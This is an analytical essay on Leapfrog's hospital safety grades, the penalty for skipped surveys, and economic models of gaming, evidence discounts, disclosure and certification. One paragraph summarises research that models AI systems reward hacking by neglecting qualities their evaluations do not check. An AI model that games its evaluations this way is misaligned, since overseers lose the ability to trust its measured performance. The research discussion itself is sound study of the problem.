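The autumn 2026 round looked similar. Castro (2026), in *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*, counts 2,366 graded hospitals, of which 900 got an A, 35 a D and three an F. Another 447 had no grade. Patients no longer see an F that partly reflects an unanswered survey, but about one hospital in six has no overall grade, even where CMS publishes the hospital's infection figures.

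In 2026 Leapfrog also introduced a reward for answering, the Full Transparency Badge, which goes to hospitals that complete and submit every section of the survey. Leapfrog is open about what the badge is for, which avoids the deception that Middlebrooks described, but a hospital can earn it whatever its answers show.

The dispute widened in November, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Leapfrog and Binder. *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades* (Gay, 2026) reports that he accuses them of giving hospitals the lowest possible scores without supporting data. *Florida AG Says Hospital Rating Group Gave Failing Scores Without Data* (Vasquez) reports that the complaint also alleges Binder introduced the rule when Leapfrog faced falling participation and a projected revenue shortfall of about $540,000. According to the complaint, Leapfrog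 earns most of its money by selling hospitals licences to advertise their grades, and those sales reached a record of more than $4 million in the 2025 financial year.

The complaint also quotes a programme manager who wrote that Binder "wanted us to make it sound like the expert panel approved it". No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, Leapfrog had a financial reason to want fewer blanks, separate from any wish to inform patients. Middlebrooks had already noted an internal document that linked higher participation to the prices Leapfrog could charge for its data.

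### What the penalty bought

More hospitals answered the survey after Leapfrog introduced the penalty. The District Court put participation at 64% in 2023 and said it rose from 73% to 79% after the 2024 change. The last two figures are apparently for 2024 and 2025. In July 2026, The Leapfrog Group (2026) reported record participation, but gave the number of hospitals and beds instead of a participation rate.

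| Survey year | Participation | Treatment of a hospital with no recent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64% | Peer average on three measures, lowest level on one |
| 2024 | 73% | Lowest level on all four from autumn |
| 2025 | 79% | Lowest level on all four |
| 2026 (July) | More than 2,400 hospitals, with over 80% of inpatient beds | No grade |

Middlebrooks took the rise as evidence that the penalty had worked. It may well have, but we can't tell from the figures how much of the increase it caused. On this reading, the biggest jump, nine percentage points, came between 2023 and 2024. Some of those hospitals may have heard about the new rule and answered in time to avoid the penalty. Others may have dropped out during the pandemic, as the plaintiffs did, and then returned.

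The order's example is also ambiguous. The hospital at the University of California, Davis, where Romano works, received a D after not participating, and he told colleagues that the grade was "the real killer". But he testified that the hospital later took part because of "peer pressure from other UC hospitals". The D may have prompted that pressure, or the other hospitals may have wanted UC Davis to take part regardless of its grade.

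Participation reached its record after Leapfrog had stopped applying the penalty. Leapfrog gives part of the credit to regional business coalitions that urge local hospitals to answer. This weakens the case that the penalty was necessary, but it does not show that the penalty had no effect. Hospitals may have expected an appeal to restore it, or found the survey easier the second time, and some may have disliked the prospect of having no grade. Despite the record, the number of hospitals with no answers in the two latest surveys barely fell, from 450 in spring 2026 to 447 in the autumn.

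A better test would compare hospitals that stood to lose a lot under the new rule with hospitals that stood to lose little. Some small rural hospitals cannot receive a grade because CMS has too little data on them. If enough of them answer the survey to allow a comparison, a rise in their participation similar to that of graded hospitals would suggest that the penalty was not the main cause.

The penalty also had harmful effects. The plaintiffs' executives testified that patients had refused surgery or left against medical advice after seeing the grades. At West Boca Medical Center, walk-in arrivals at the emergency department fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by only 3%. The comparison is useful because ambulance patients generally do not choose their hospital. However, it comes from a party to the case, and Leapfrog had also bought online advertisements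 that showed the grades to people searching for these hospitals.

Whether that diversion harmed patients depends on whether the hospitals they avoided were less safe. If the low grades were accurate, some patients may have been better off elsewhere.

### What the survey answers are worth

When another hospital answers the survey, the main additions to its grade are the seven structure and process measures that Leapfrog cannot get from CMS. These are mostly the hospital's own account of what it does. Their construct validity depends on whether hospitals that report better practices also harm fewer patients.

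Leapfrog's best-known statistic, cited on its website, is an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that patients are twice as likely to die of a preventable problem at a hospital graded C, D or F as at one graded A. But outcomes make up half of the grade, so it could predict deaths even if the survey answers predicted nothing. A more direct check would compare the answers with CMS outcomes across participating hospitals, separately for each measure. Middlebrooks found no evidence in the trial record that the penalty had improved safety outcomes.

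The fall in national infection rates is weak evidence that the penalty worked. Leapfrog reports that central line bloodstream infections fell by 50% between autumn 2022 and spring 2026, and three other kinds of infection by 30% to 45%. But autumn 2022 was two years before the rule changed, and several infection rates were then at their highest since 2016, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

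The survey scores are also so high that they do little to distinguish one hospital from another. The average is 362 out of 400, so most participants must be close to the top on most of the four measures. Good practice may be that common, or hospitals may describe themselves generously, and the scores alone cannot show which. Either way, a new participant will probably report about 90 out of 100 on each measure, close to the score the old peer average would have given it. The survey is most informative when it identifies the occasional hospital that does badly, but such a hospital has the strongest reason to describe itself generously once a blank counts as the lowest score.

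Medication ordering is a partial exception. When a doctor prescribes through a computer, the software should warn of a wrong dose or a dangerous drug combination. Leapfrog's measure includes a simulated test of whether the hospital's system catches common errors like these. A hospital that has bought the software but switched off the warnings can truthfully report that it has a system, but it should do badly on the test. Questions about leadership or safety culture have no comparable check if the hospital only has to attest that it follows the practice.

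The test examines the software, not whether doctors heed its warnings, and a hospital could adjust its system to suit the test. A hospital that takes it can still learn something new. The share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard for medication ordering rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. Over the same years, the share meeting the bar-code standard, which scores how fully a hospital has deployed the equipment, rose from 47% to 93%. Most of that period came before the new rule, so hospitals had other reasons to adopt both systems.

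The new rule treated these kinds of evidence the same. A hospital that skipped the survey got 15 for both medication ordering and hand hygiene, although the medication measure included a test and the hand hygiene measure relied more on the hospital's own account. Leapfrog could have applied the penalty only to medication ordering, which would have been less demanding for hospitals and would have pushed them to report on the measure that was harder to fake.

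## The choice between a blank, a cheap proxy and a real measurement

A hospital with no hand hygiene score can leave the entry blank, write a hygiene policy, or pay for sensors that count how often staff clean their hands. A small model with invented numbers shows how the scoring rule affects that choice.

### Three options and their payoffs

Suppose the missing dimension has weight w and a blank scores b, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cheap proxy, such as the policy, scores p and costs c to produce. A real measurement scores the true value t and costs more, C. If the hospital knows all these numbers and cares only about points and costs, which it counts in the same units, its payoffs are:

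| Option | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Leave the blank | wb |
| Cheap proxy | wp − c |
| Real measurement | wt − C |

Lowering b makes the blank less attractive, and the hospital fills it once either alternative pays more. But it prefers the real measurement to the proxy only if

w(t − p) > C − c

and b does not appear in this inequality. A harsher penalty can get the blank filled, but on its own it cannot move a hospital from the policy to the sensors. Giving the dimension more weight helps only if the truth scores better than the proxy. If the proxy scores better, more weight makes the proxy more tempting.

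Let w = 100, p = 0.7, t = 0.6, c = 10 and C = 30. Whatever a blank scores, the policy is then worth 60 to the hospital and the sensors are worth 30, so the hospital never buys the sensors. It leaves the blank if b is above 0.6 and writes the policy if b is below.

### An evidence discount

The scorer could instead give the policy less credit because it is weak evidence of clean hands. With a simple evidence discount, she scores the policy at kp + (1 − k)b, where p is the proxy's full score, b is the score for a blank, and k lies between 0 and 1. If k is 1, she counts the proxy in full, and if k is 0, she treats it as a blank. A real measurement still counts in full.

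| Blank scores (b) | Credit for weak evidence (k) | Blank | Proxy | Real measurement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 | 65 | 60 | 30 | Blank |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 65 | 56 | 30 | Blank |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 | Proxy |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 30 | Real measurement |

Only the harsh penalty and the discount together produce a real measurement. When k is 0.2, b has four-fifths of the weight in the proxy's score, so lowering b reduces that score almost as much as it reduces the blank's. In this example, a scorer who gives blanks zero needs k below about 0.57 to get a real measurement, and one who sets k at 0.2 needs b below 0.3. Combining the discount with a generous score for blanks can raise a bad proxy's score. With b at 0.65 and k at 0.2, a policy that deserved 0.4 would get 0.6.

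Now suppose the hospital's true value is 0.3. With b = 0 and k = 0.2, the sensors bring no net gain and the policy brings a net gain of 4, so the hospital writes the policy. Cutting k to 0.1 would make the policy unprofitable, but the sensors would still bring no more than the blank. No discount can make the sensors worthwhile, because they cost 30 and would reveal a score of only 30. The discount at k = 0.2 does separate hospitals, since only those with true values above 0.34 choose to measure, and a reader who knew the costs could draw conclusions about the rest.

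Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a more general argument for discounting. In their model, a scorer sees

x = η + mβγ

where η is what the agent would have shown without any incentive, γ is the agent's skill at gaming, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is how strongly the score responds to the data. The scorer wants the score to match η. Because γ differs between agents, she cannot simply subtract the same amount of gaming from everyone.

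Suppose she starts with β = 1, sees the gaming that follows and keeps re-estimating. She might settle at 0.7, where the rule fits the data that agents produce in response to it. Frankel and Kartik prove that she would do better with a lower figure, perhaps 0.6. A small cut from 0.7 loses almost no accuracy, because 0.7 was the best fit, but it reduces gaming and so makes the data more informative.

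This is hard to stick to, because once β is 0.6, the cleaner data might justify 0.75, and the scorer will be tempted to raise it. Competition adds to the temptation, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses out to banks that don't. Raters who compete for customers could face the same pressure. The argument also assumes that the data contain some information about η, and a hygiene policy may contain none.

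A stricter pass mark can also discourage gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can do nothing, manipulate their score, or make the greater effort of improving their real qualifications. A firm that anticipates manipulation sets a higher threshold, and more applicants improve, because improvement tends to raise a score further than manipulation does. In the hospital example, however, the policy scores higher than a real measurement would, so a higher pass mark would favour the policy. Measuring hand hygiene also differs from improvement in the model because it reveals the hospital's quality without changing it.

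### Where the assumptions fail

An evidence discount works only if the scorer can tell weak evidence from strong. Suppose she mistakes each for the other a quarter of the time. With b = 0 and k = 0.2, the proxy's expected payoff rises from 4 to 18 and the real measurement's falls from 30 to 18. If she makes mistakes any more often, the hospital goes back to the proxy. The hospital also has a reason to confuse her, because it could spend up to 40 on a policy that passes for strong evidence before the sensors, with their payoff of 30, became the better choice.

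Some organisations want a real measurement for their own use. A hospital might use the sensor data to find the wards where staff skip handwashing. If blanks score zero and there is no discount, the hospital will measure only if that knowledge is worth more to it than the entire cost of the sensors, which is 30. With k at 0.2, even the hospital with a true value of 0.3 will measure if the knowledge is worth more than 4. The discount therefore works best on organisations that already have some interest in knowing the true value.

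Fear of exposure may also deter organisations from using proxies. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, discusses the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more. He told MIT Sloan that people in such jobs are not evil but "feel like they have to manufacture somehow" to keep their jobs.

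In the example without a discount, the hospital switches to sensors only if the expected loss from exposure exceeds 30. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss from being exposed must exceed 600, six times the most that the dimension can add to the score. Exposure is also a much weaker threat when the proxy is honest. The Wells Fargo accounts were illegal, but a hospital that publishes a hygiene policy and calls it a hygiene policy isn't concealing anything.

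Agents differ in how much gaming bothers them. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) represents this by multiplying each agent's cost of manipulation by a number. If blanks score zero and there is no discount, a hospital that multiplies the cost of the policy by five would get only 20 points from it, so it buys the sensors and earns 60. A less scrupulous hospital of the same quality earns 70.

Even a real measurement may not show the true value. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on American nursing homes, finds that the homes respond strongly to a central inspection and drop nearly all the changes as soon as it is over. The ratings therefore probably overstate the care residents get the rest of the year. They still predict which homes are better, and that is mostly what someone choosing a home needs to know.

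Measuring quality can be expensive. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* counts 162 quality metrics that Johns Hopkins Hospital reported to outside bodies in 2018. According to HealthLeaders, reporting them took 108,478 hours and cost about $5.0 million in staff time and $0.6 million in vendor fees. Metrics drawn from billing claims cost $37,554 each per year, and those that staff extracted from patients' charts cost $33,871. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study at Johns Hopkins Suggests Quality Improvement of Hospital Quality Metrics* (2023) explains that electronic metrics took far less time and money. The cost of a measurement therefore depends partly on how a hospital keeps its records, and better records could lower C.

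Small organisations may not be able to wait for that. Suppose the sensors would cost a small hospital the equivalent of 70 points. With b = 0 and k = 0.2, it writes the policy and scores 14, although its true value is 60. *American College of Surgeons Operative Standards and Breast Cancer Outcomes* warns that reporting can unduly burden poorly resourced hospitals, and argues for more reporting only when there is strong evidence that patients benefit. A scorer can avoid some of this unfairness by paying for the measurement herself or using existing records, as Leapfrog does with infection data from CMS.

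Proxies are also getting easier to produce. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) studies machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle, where AI has made routine, score-raising work easy, and contestants do too much of it and too little creative work. If AI cut the cost of the hygiene policy from 10 to nothing, a hospital would net 14 instead of 4 from the discounted policy. Hospitals with true values between 0.34 and 0.44 would then stop measuring and write policies instead.

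### When tasks compete for attention

The model so far treats one dimension in isolation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) ask what happens when several tasks compete for the same person's attention. They consider a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they assume nobody can measure. If the teacher earns a bonus for test results, each hour spent teaching higher-order thinking instead of basic skills costs the teacher part of that bonus.

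In their model, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly extra effort on each task becomes harder for the teacher, and C₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes when the teacher puts more effort into the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the test results.

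If there is no noise and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best bonus rate is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0). The rate falls to 0.5 if the tasks compete and C₁₂ is 0.5, and rises to 1.5 if teaching one makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5. So even when a test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus can be weak if the test leaves out a task that competes with the one it measures.

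Holmström and Milgrom's strongest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder gives no attention to these unmeasured qualities, that he can shift his attention freely between tasks, and that he will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If he is willing to work forty hours a week for a fixed fee, he will divide them however the owner likes. If the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time, the builder might work fifty hours, but he will spend them all on speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

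Manipulation is another reason for weak incentives. In his lecture, Holmström describes a measure that is the sum of useful effort and manipulation, though only useful effort has value. Suppose each costs the agent half the square of the effort spent on it. If the reward per unit of the measure is α, the agent puts effort α into each, and the total gain after costs is α − α². This gain is greatest when α is one half and falls to zero when α is 1, which would be the ideal rate without manipulation.

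The lecture says an employer can encourage a task that is hard to measure by paying for whatever poor measure exists, or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. Raters who penalise blanks do something like the first. A rater could try the second by lowering the stakes of the whole grade. In the three-option model, if w falls from 100 to 10, the policy earns the hospital at most 7 points but takes effort equivalent to 10, so the hospital leaves the item blank even when a blank scores zero. The hospital then wastes no time on filler, but outsiders don't learn anything about its hand hygiene.

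This case for weak incentives depends on people doing the unmeasured work for other reasons. Nurses presumably want to keep patients free of infection whether or not anyone grades them. A company that could save money by neglecting safety may have no such motive. A rater also controls only its own grade, not the financial pressures that already favour other tasks.

### Evidence that effort moves

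Experiments on this give mixed results. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories bonuses for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers gave up some quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. An earlier version of the paper lists several studies that support the theory and three field experiments in which rewarding quantity had no detectable effect on quality.

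*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) examines a case closer to a public rating. After American nursing homes had to publish certain quality measures, their scores improved on the reported dimensions and got worse on unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, which suggests that staff shifted their attention to the reported dimensions.

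Evidence from family doctors is weaker. *General practice incentives*, a review of the international literature, finds that performance pay combined with other payments probably brings small improvements, mostly in processes such as recording patients' risk factors. It finds too little evidence to conclude that patients' health improves. Some studies suggest that aspects of care that carried no incentive did not improve, which is a milder problem than the decline Lu found.

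Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same theory to AI systems, which developers train to score well on evaluations, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a system gives each evaluated quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and each unevaluated one a weight of (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true importance, r is the reward for it, and λ is how far the reward drives the system's behaviour. They prove that such a system puts too little effort into unevaluated qualities, and that the shortfall is strict if effort is equally productive across all qualities.

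They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair adds one quality to check, ten tools give 55 qualities and twenty give 210. Coverage then shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. The count gives every quality equal weight, though many may hardly matter. Unlike hospital raters, developers can often calculate r from the reward model itself, and so predict before release which qualities a system will neglect.

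### When somebody chooses the measure

In all of these models, the available measures are fixed. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) instead lets an employer choose how finely to sort performance data, with more informative ratings costing her more. One example is a call centre that uses software to rate the tone of conversations. When a worker has several tasks, the employer should spend more on assessing the ones the worker is more inclined to neglect. A rater who followed this advice would spend her checking budget on the aspects of care that hospitals are most tempted to neglect, which may not be the ones with the most easily available data.

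The best test also depends on how people respond to it. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) studies a tester who has two requirements and wants above all to avoid passing anyone unqualified. If candidates can only fake their qualities, she should set tests stricter than her real requirements and give them in a fixed order, though some qualified candidates will fail. If candidates can only improve their qualities, she should test both at once, against her real requirements. Testing both at once also prevents some tricks, such as a bank buying liquid assets to pass a liquidity test and then selling them to pass a leverage test.

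More testing is not always possible. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) consider an employer who keeps a worker on probation and cannot commit to her future decisions. A bad worker can fake good results, and the need to deter this limits how intensively the employer can test. She ends up either deciding correctly but late, or deciding at once and risking a mistake.

Sometimes the agent chooses the measure. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) shows how valuable that choice can be. Suppose a worker always succeeds if she tries and succeeds half the time if she doesn't. Success is worth 1 to her employer, and trying costs her 0.1. If the employer can see whether she succeeds, a wage of 0.2 for success is enough to make her try. She then gains 0.1 after the cost of trying, and he keeps 0.8.

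If the worker now chooses an indicator that counts every success as a pass, but also 60% of failures, she will pass 80% of the time without trying. The employer then has to pay her 0.5 for each pass to make trying worthwhile, which leaves her with 0.4 and the employer with 0.5. She still works and the total is still 0.9, so the vaguer measure wastes nothing in this model. But a hospital's patients want to know how safe it is, and the worker in this example earns four times as much by making her results harder to see.

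## What tests organisations choose when silence counts against them

A rater with a published method says in advance how it will score a blank, so the hospital in the three-option model could look up its score. Buyers and investors usually have no such rule. When a company shows them no test result, they have to guess why, and they offer less if they suspect it of hiding something. The company therefore has to work out what they will infer, which depends partly on which tests they think it could have taken.

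### Unravelling

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller knows her own quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If buyers assume that a silent seller is average, at 0.5, every seller above 0.5 will prove her quality to get a better price. The sellers who stay silent now average 0.25, so buyers cut the price they pay silent sellers to 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 then prove their quality too, and the price falls to 0.125. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by proving her quality.

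Economists call this unravelling. Buyers offer silent sellers less and less, because they base the price on the average of the sellers who did not report. In the earlier example, the peer average drifted upwards because the scorer credited silent agents with the average of those who reported.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because buyers can check or because the law punishes false advertising. The salesman can also be as vague as he likes, as long as what he says is true. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism": he assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The salesman knows this, so he tells the buyer everything. The economist Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

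So buyers can come to assume the worst about missing information without any rater imposing that assumption. But Milgrom's result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

### When the seller may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. He argued that investors cannot be sure a manager has a forecast, so they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

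In the example, suppose that a fraction r of sellers have no result to show, whatever their quality. Call the price of silence N. A seller with a result hides it if it is below N, so the silent group contains the sellers with no result, who average 0.5, and the sellers with results below N, who average N/2. Buyers pay the average of the whole group:

N = (r/2 + (1 − r)N²/2) / (r + (1 − r)N)

The solution is N = √r / (1 + √r), where N is the value of silence and r is the share of sellers with no result. Silence is worth 0.41 if half of sellers have no result, 0.24 if a tenth have none, and 0.09 if one in a hundred has none. Unravelling is the limiting case, in which r and the value of silence both go to zero.

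Sellers who have no evidence to show lose from this. At r = 0.1 they are worth 0.5 on average and get 0.24. Leapfrog made an unravelling argument when it claimed that hospitals decline its survey because they have something to hide. Judge Middlebrooks replied that two weeks of staff time is reason enough to decline, which was closer to Dye's argument. The right penalty for declining depends on how many hospitals have that innocent reason, which nobody had measured.

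The price of silence is also the lowest average that any cutoff can produce for the silent group. At r = 0.1, that minimum is 0.24, and it occurs when the cutoff is also 0.24. If sellers hid only results below 0.1, the silent group would average 0.29, and if they hid everything below 0.5, it would average 0.30. Hiding one more result lowers the group's average if the result is below that average and raises it if the result is above. Ostaszewski and Gietzmann, in *Value creation with dyes disclosure option*, identify Dye's cutoff as this minimum.

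### A seller who chooses her own test

In Dye's model, managers either have information or do not. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) let the seller decide what to find out. They give the example of a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. If the journal asks for revisions, she tells employers. If it rejects the paper, she says nothing, and employers cannot tell whether she was rejected, is still waiting or never submitted.

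In the model, the seller starts out knowing no more about her product than buyers do. She privately picks one of the available tests, which may produce a result she can prove or nothing. She sees what happened and decides whether to show it to buyers, who learn which test she took only if she shows them the result. Buyers then pay a price equal to the product's expected quality, given what they have seen.

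Each test has a nondisclosure price, which is what buyers would pay a silent seller if they knew she had taken that test. For a test that reveals quality exactly but fails with probability r, this price is √r / (1 + √r), as in the example. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller chooses the test with the lowest nondisclosure price, a result they call the minimum principle. This can seem counterintuitive, because that test makes her silence most suspicious to buyers.

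The proof compares what happens when buyers can and cannot see a change of test. Suppose test A gives no result half the time and test B gives none a tenth of the time, so their nondisclosure prices are 0.41 and 0.24. If buyers expect A and the seller takes A, her average price is 0.5, because buyers who guess the test correctly don't overpay or underpay on average. If she secretly switches to B, buyers still pay 0.41 when she discloses nothing, but she gets a result 90% of the time instead of 50%. She discloses any result above 0.41, and her average price rises to 0.57.

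Buyers who understand this will stop expecting A. If they expect B, she gets 0.24 when she stays silent, and secretly switching to A would cut her average price to 0.38, so she stays with B. The same reasoning rules out any test that has an alternative with a lower nondisclosure price.

She gets 0.5 on average, the same as if no tests existed, so the whole cost of the test is a loss to her. Yet once buyers expect her to take test B, she will pay up to 0.26 for it, because staying silent would get her only 0.24. If the test costs more than about 0.11, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody tests and silence carries no penalty. Buyers' expectations determine which equilibrium occurs, so testing could become common or die out without any change in the tests.

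The minimum principle favours real measurement. If one test is at least as accurate as another and fails no more often, its nondisclosure price is the same or lower, so sellers will choose it. Sellers can hide bad results, and this option is worth more with an accurate test because its results vary more widely. In the fixed-penalty model, the hospital chose the policy over the sensors because the policy was cheaper and scored well. The seller in DeMarzo and colleagues' model has no such reason to pick a poor test, because buyers discount its results correctly and, in the basic model, every test is free.

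### Why the pass mark is low

Accuracy helps the seller only near the point where she switches from hiding results to showing them. The nondisclosure price depends on which results she hides, so it doesn't change if she reports every result she would have shown as "pass". A pass/fail test with its pass mark at N therefore serves her exactly as well as one that reports quality to two decimal places. If the pass/fail test is cheaper or fails less often, she will choose it.

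At r = 0.1, that means a test with a pass mark of 0.24. The next table gives the same calculation for other values of r. It also shows the share of the variance in quality that buyers' prices capture, and the pass mark at which they would capture the most.

| Chance of no result (r) | Price of silence and chosen pass mark | Average quality behind a pass | Variation captured | Most informative pass mark | Variation captured at that mark |
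|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 21% | 0.62 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 22% | 0.50 | 74% |

Sellers choose easier tests when their excuse for silence is less believable. When almost every seller could have a result, buyers treat silence as close to an admission of failure, so sellers want a test that almost everyone passes. At r = 0.01, about 90% of sellers can show a pass, and buyers learn little from it. Prices capture only slightly more of the variation in quality than they do when half of all tests fail.

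This problem comes from pass/fail tests, not from suspicion itself. If sellers at r = 0.01 published their exact scores, prices would capture about 97% of the variation. The sellers would neither gain nor lose on average, so even a slight extra cost would lead them to choose the pass/fail test instead. A rater who penalises silent companies more heavily may therefore get more certificates but less information, unless she also controls what the certificates report.

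Some sellers do have a reason to choose harder tests. DeMarzo and colleagues consider a seller who has a private hunch about her product's quality. In equilibria where sellers with favourable and unfavourable hunches behave differently, those with favourable hunches choose a test hard enough to deter the others from imitating them. Volunteering for a test well above the usual standard can then itself be evidence that a seller's hunch is favourable.

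The seller's choice of test also depends on her attitude to risk. If she dislikes uncertainty about her price, she picks an easier test than the one in the table, and an organisation that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment probably does the same. She may pick a harder test if she gains more from very good outcomes than she loses from bad ones, for example because she can keep the product when the price is low.

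### Raising the pass mark

At r = 0.1, a seller with quality 0.25 passes the test that sellers choose and gets a price of 0.62. If she had failed, she would have got 0.24, which is much closer to her true quality. Prices would therefore be more accurate if sellers like her did not pass. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the most informative pass mark is halfway between the price of a pass and the price of silence, and is always higher than the mark sellers choose. In this example it is 0.54, and the price is 0.77 after a pass and 0.31 after silence.

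A regulator can achieve this by setting a minimum standard. If the minimum is 0.54, sellers choose 0.54, because any harder test would have a higher nondisclosure price. The regulator does not need to find the ideal mark, because in this example any mark between 0.24 and about 0.83 is more informative than the one sellers would choose themselves. The higher standard also makes silence less damaging, since the products without a certificate now include more decent ones.

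When testing is expensive, a minimum standard can also save money. DeMarzo and colleagues extend the model to sellers whose testing costs differ for reasons unrelated to quality. In their numerical example, testing costs a fifth of the value of a good product on average, and 47% of sellers take the test. Those sellers receive an average of 57% of that value before subtracting the cost of the test, while silent sellers receive 44%, although the untested products are no worse on average than the tested ones. Organisations that can test cheaply gain at the expense of those that cannot, much as the small hospital lost under the fixed penalty.

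Raising the pass mark slightly in that setting makes silence less costly, so fewer sellers test and some information is lost. But the nondisclosure price is at its minimum at the mark sellers choose and barely moves near it, so the loss is tiny compared with the gain from a more meaningful pass. The proof covers only small increases. A regulator who raises the mark a lot could lose more from falling participation than she gains.

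Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, focus on which sellers choose to be certified. Their sellers know their own quality and pay a cost c to apply for a certificate. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a certifier that publishes exact scores attracts only sellers above 2c, because the rest do better to save the fee and be taken for an average uncertified seller. If c is 0.4, only those above 0.8 apply. A pass/fail certificate with a pass mark of 0.5 attracts everyone above 0.5, and cuts the average squared error in buyers' estimates from 0.043 to 0.021. Exact scores do better when applying is cheap, with an error below 0.001 at c = 0.1.

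Adding finer grades at the top can work better than both. In what Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading, middling sellers receive a plain pass and the best receive their exact scores. At c = 0.4 this halves the error again, to about 0.011, because middling sellers still take part and the scores still show how good the best sellers are.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also found that only five of 174 voluntary eco-labels from rich countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. They warn that the difference may arise partly because governments prefer to require labels for qualities that are easy to measure.

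A regulator who wants a better-informed market may prefer a less precise test. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024), the regulator chooses the test but a profit-seeking certifier sets the fee. If the test is very precise, the certifier charges so much that only some sellers buy it. The rest can then plausibly claim that they have no result to disclose, as in Dye's model. A test that lumps the worst results together leads to a lower fee, and every seller buys it and discloses the result. This finding depends on better products being more costly for the seller to part with, which is true of many goods but less obviously of a safety record.

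Asseyer and Weksler point to Energy Star, which covers 96% of the American dishwasher market, and to finely graded credit ratings, which only about half of American municipal bonds have. Two examples cannot establish the pattern, and the labels differ in many ways besides precision. The argument is still compatible with a higher pass mark, because a certificate can be both coarse and demanding, as DeMarzo and colleagues' minimum standard is.

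### Certifiers that sell reassurance

Sellers often buy certificates from an organisation that designs the test and earns its income from the fees. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) examines what a monopoly certifier would reveal about sellers who already know their quality. In a class of cases, the certifier's best policy is to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can nevertheless capture a large share of the value that sellers and buyers create.

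*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) uses a version of this result as a benchmark, which shows how a certificate can sell even when it conveys no information. Products in the model are of high or low quality, and each seller privately knows the probability θ that hers is high. Buyers choose how much to buy, and in the running example a seller earns θ² if buyers believe her probability is θ. The values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so without a certifier buyers treat every seller as average (θ = ½), and each earns ¼.

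Now a certifier offers a certificate for ¼ and does no testing. Buyers assume that a seller without the certificate is the worst type, and pay her nothing extra. Every seller above the lowest type buys the certificate, so buyers assume that a seller who has it is average. She earns ¼ and hands all of it to the certifier. This is a clear case of compliance theatre, even though nobody is fooled. Buyers learn nothing new from the certificate, and the sellers lose everything they used to earn.

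Competition between certifiers probably helps because better sellers would pay a rival for a certificate that sets them apart from the average. Lizzeri finds that such competition can lead to full revelation, though a market with several certifiers may still end up with a weak test. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that an empty certificate has an advantage, since producers have no reason to bribe a certifier who reveals nothing.

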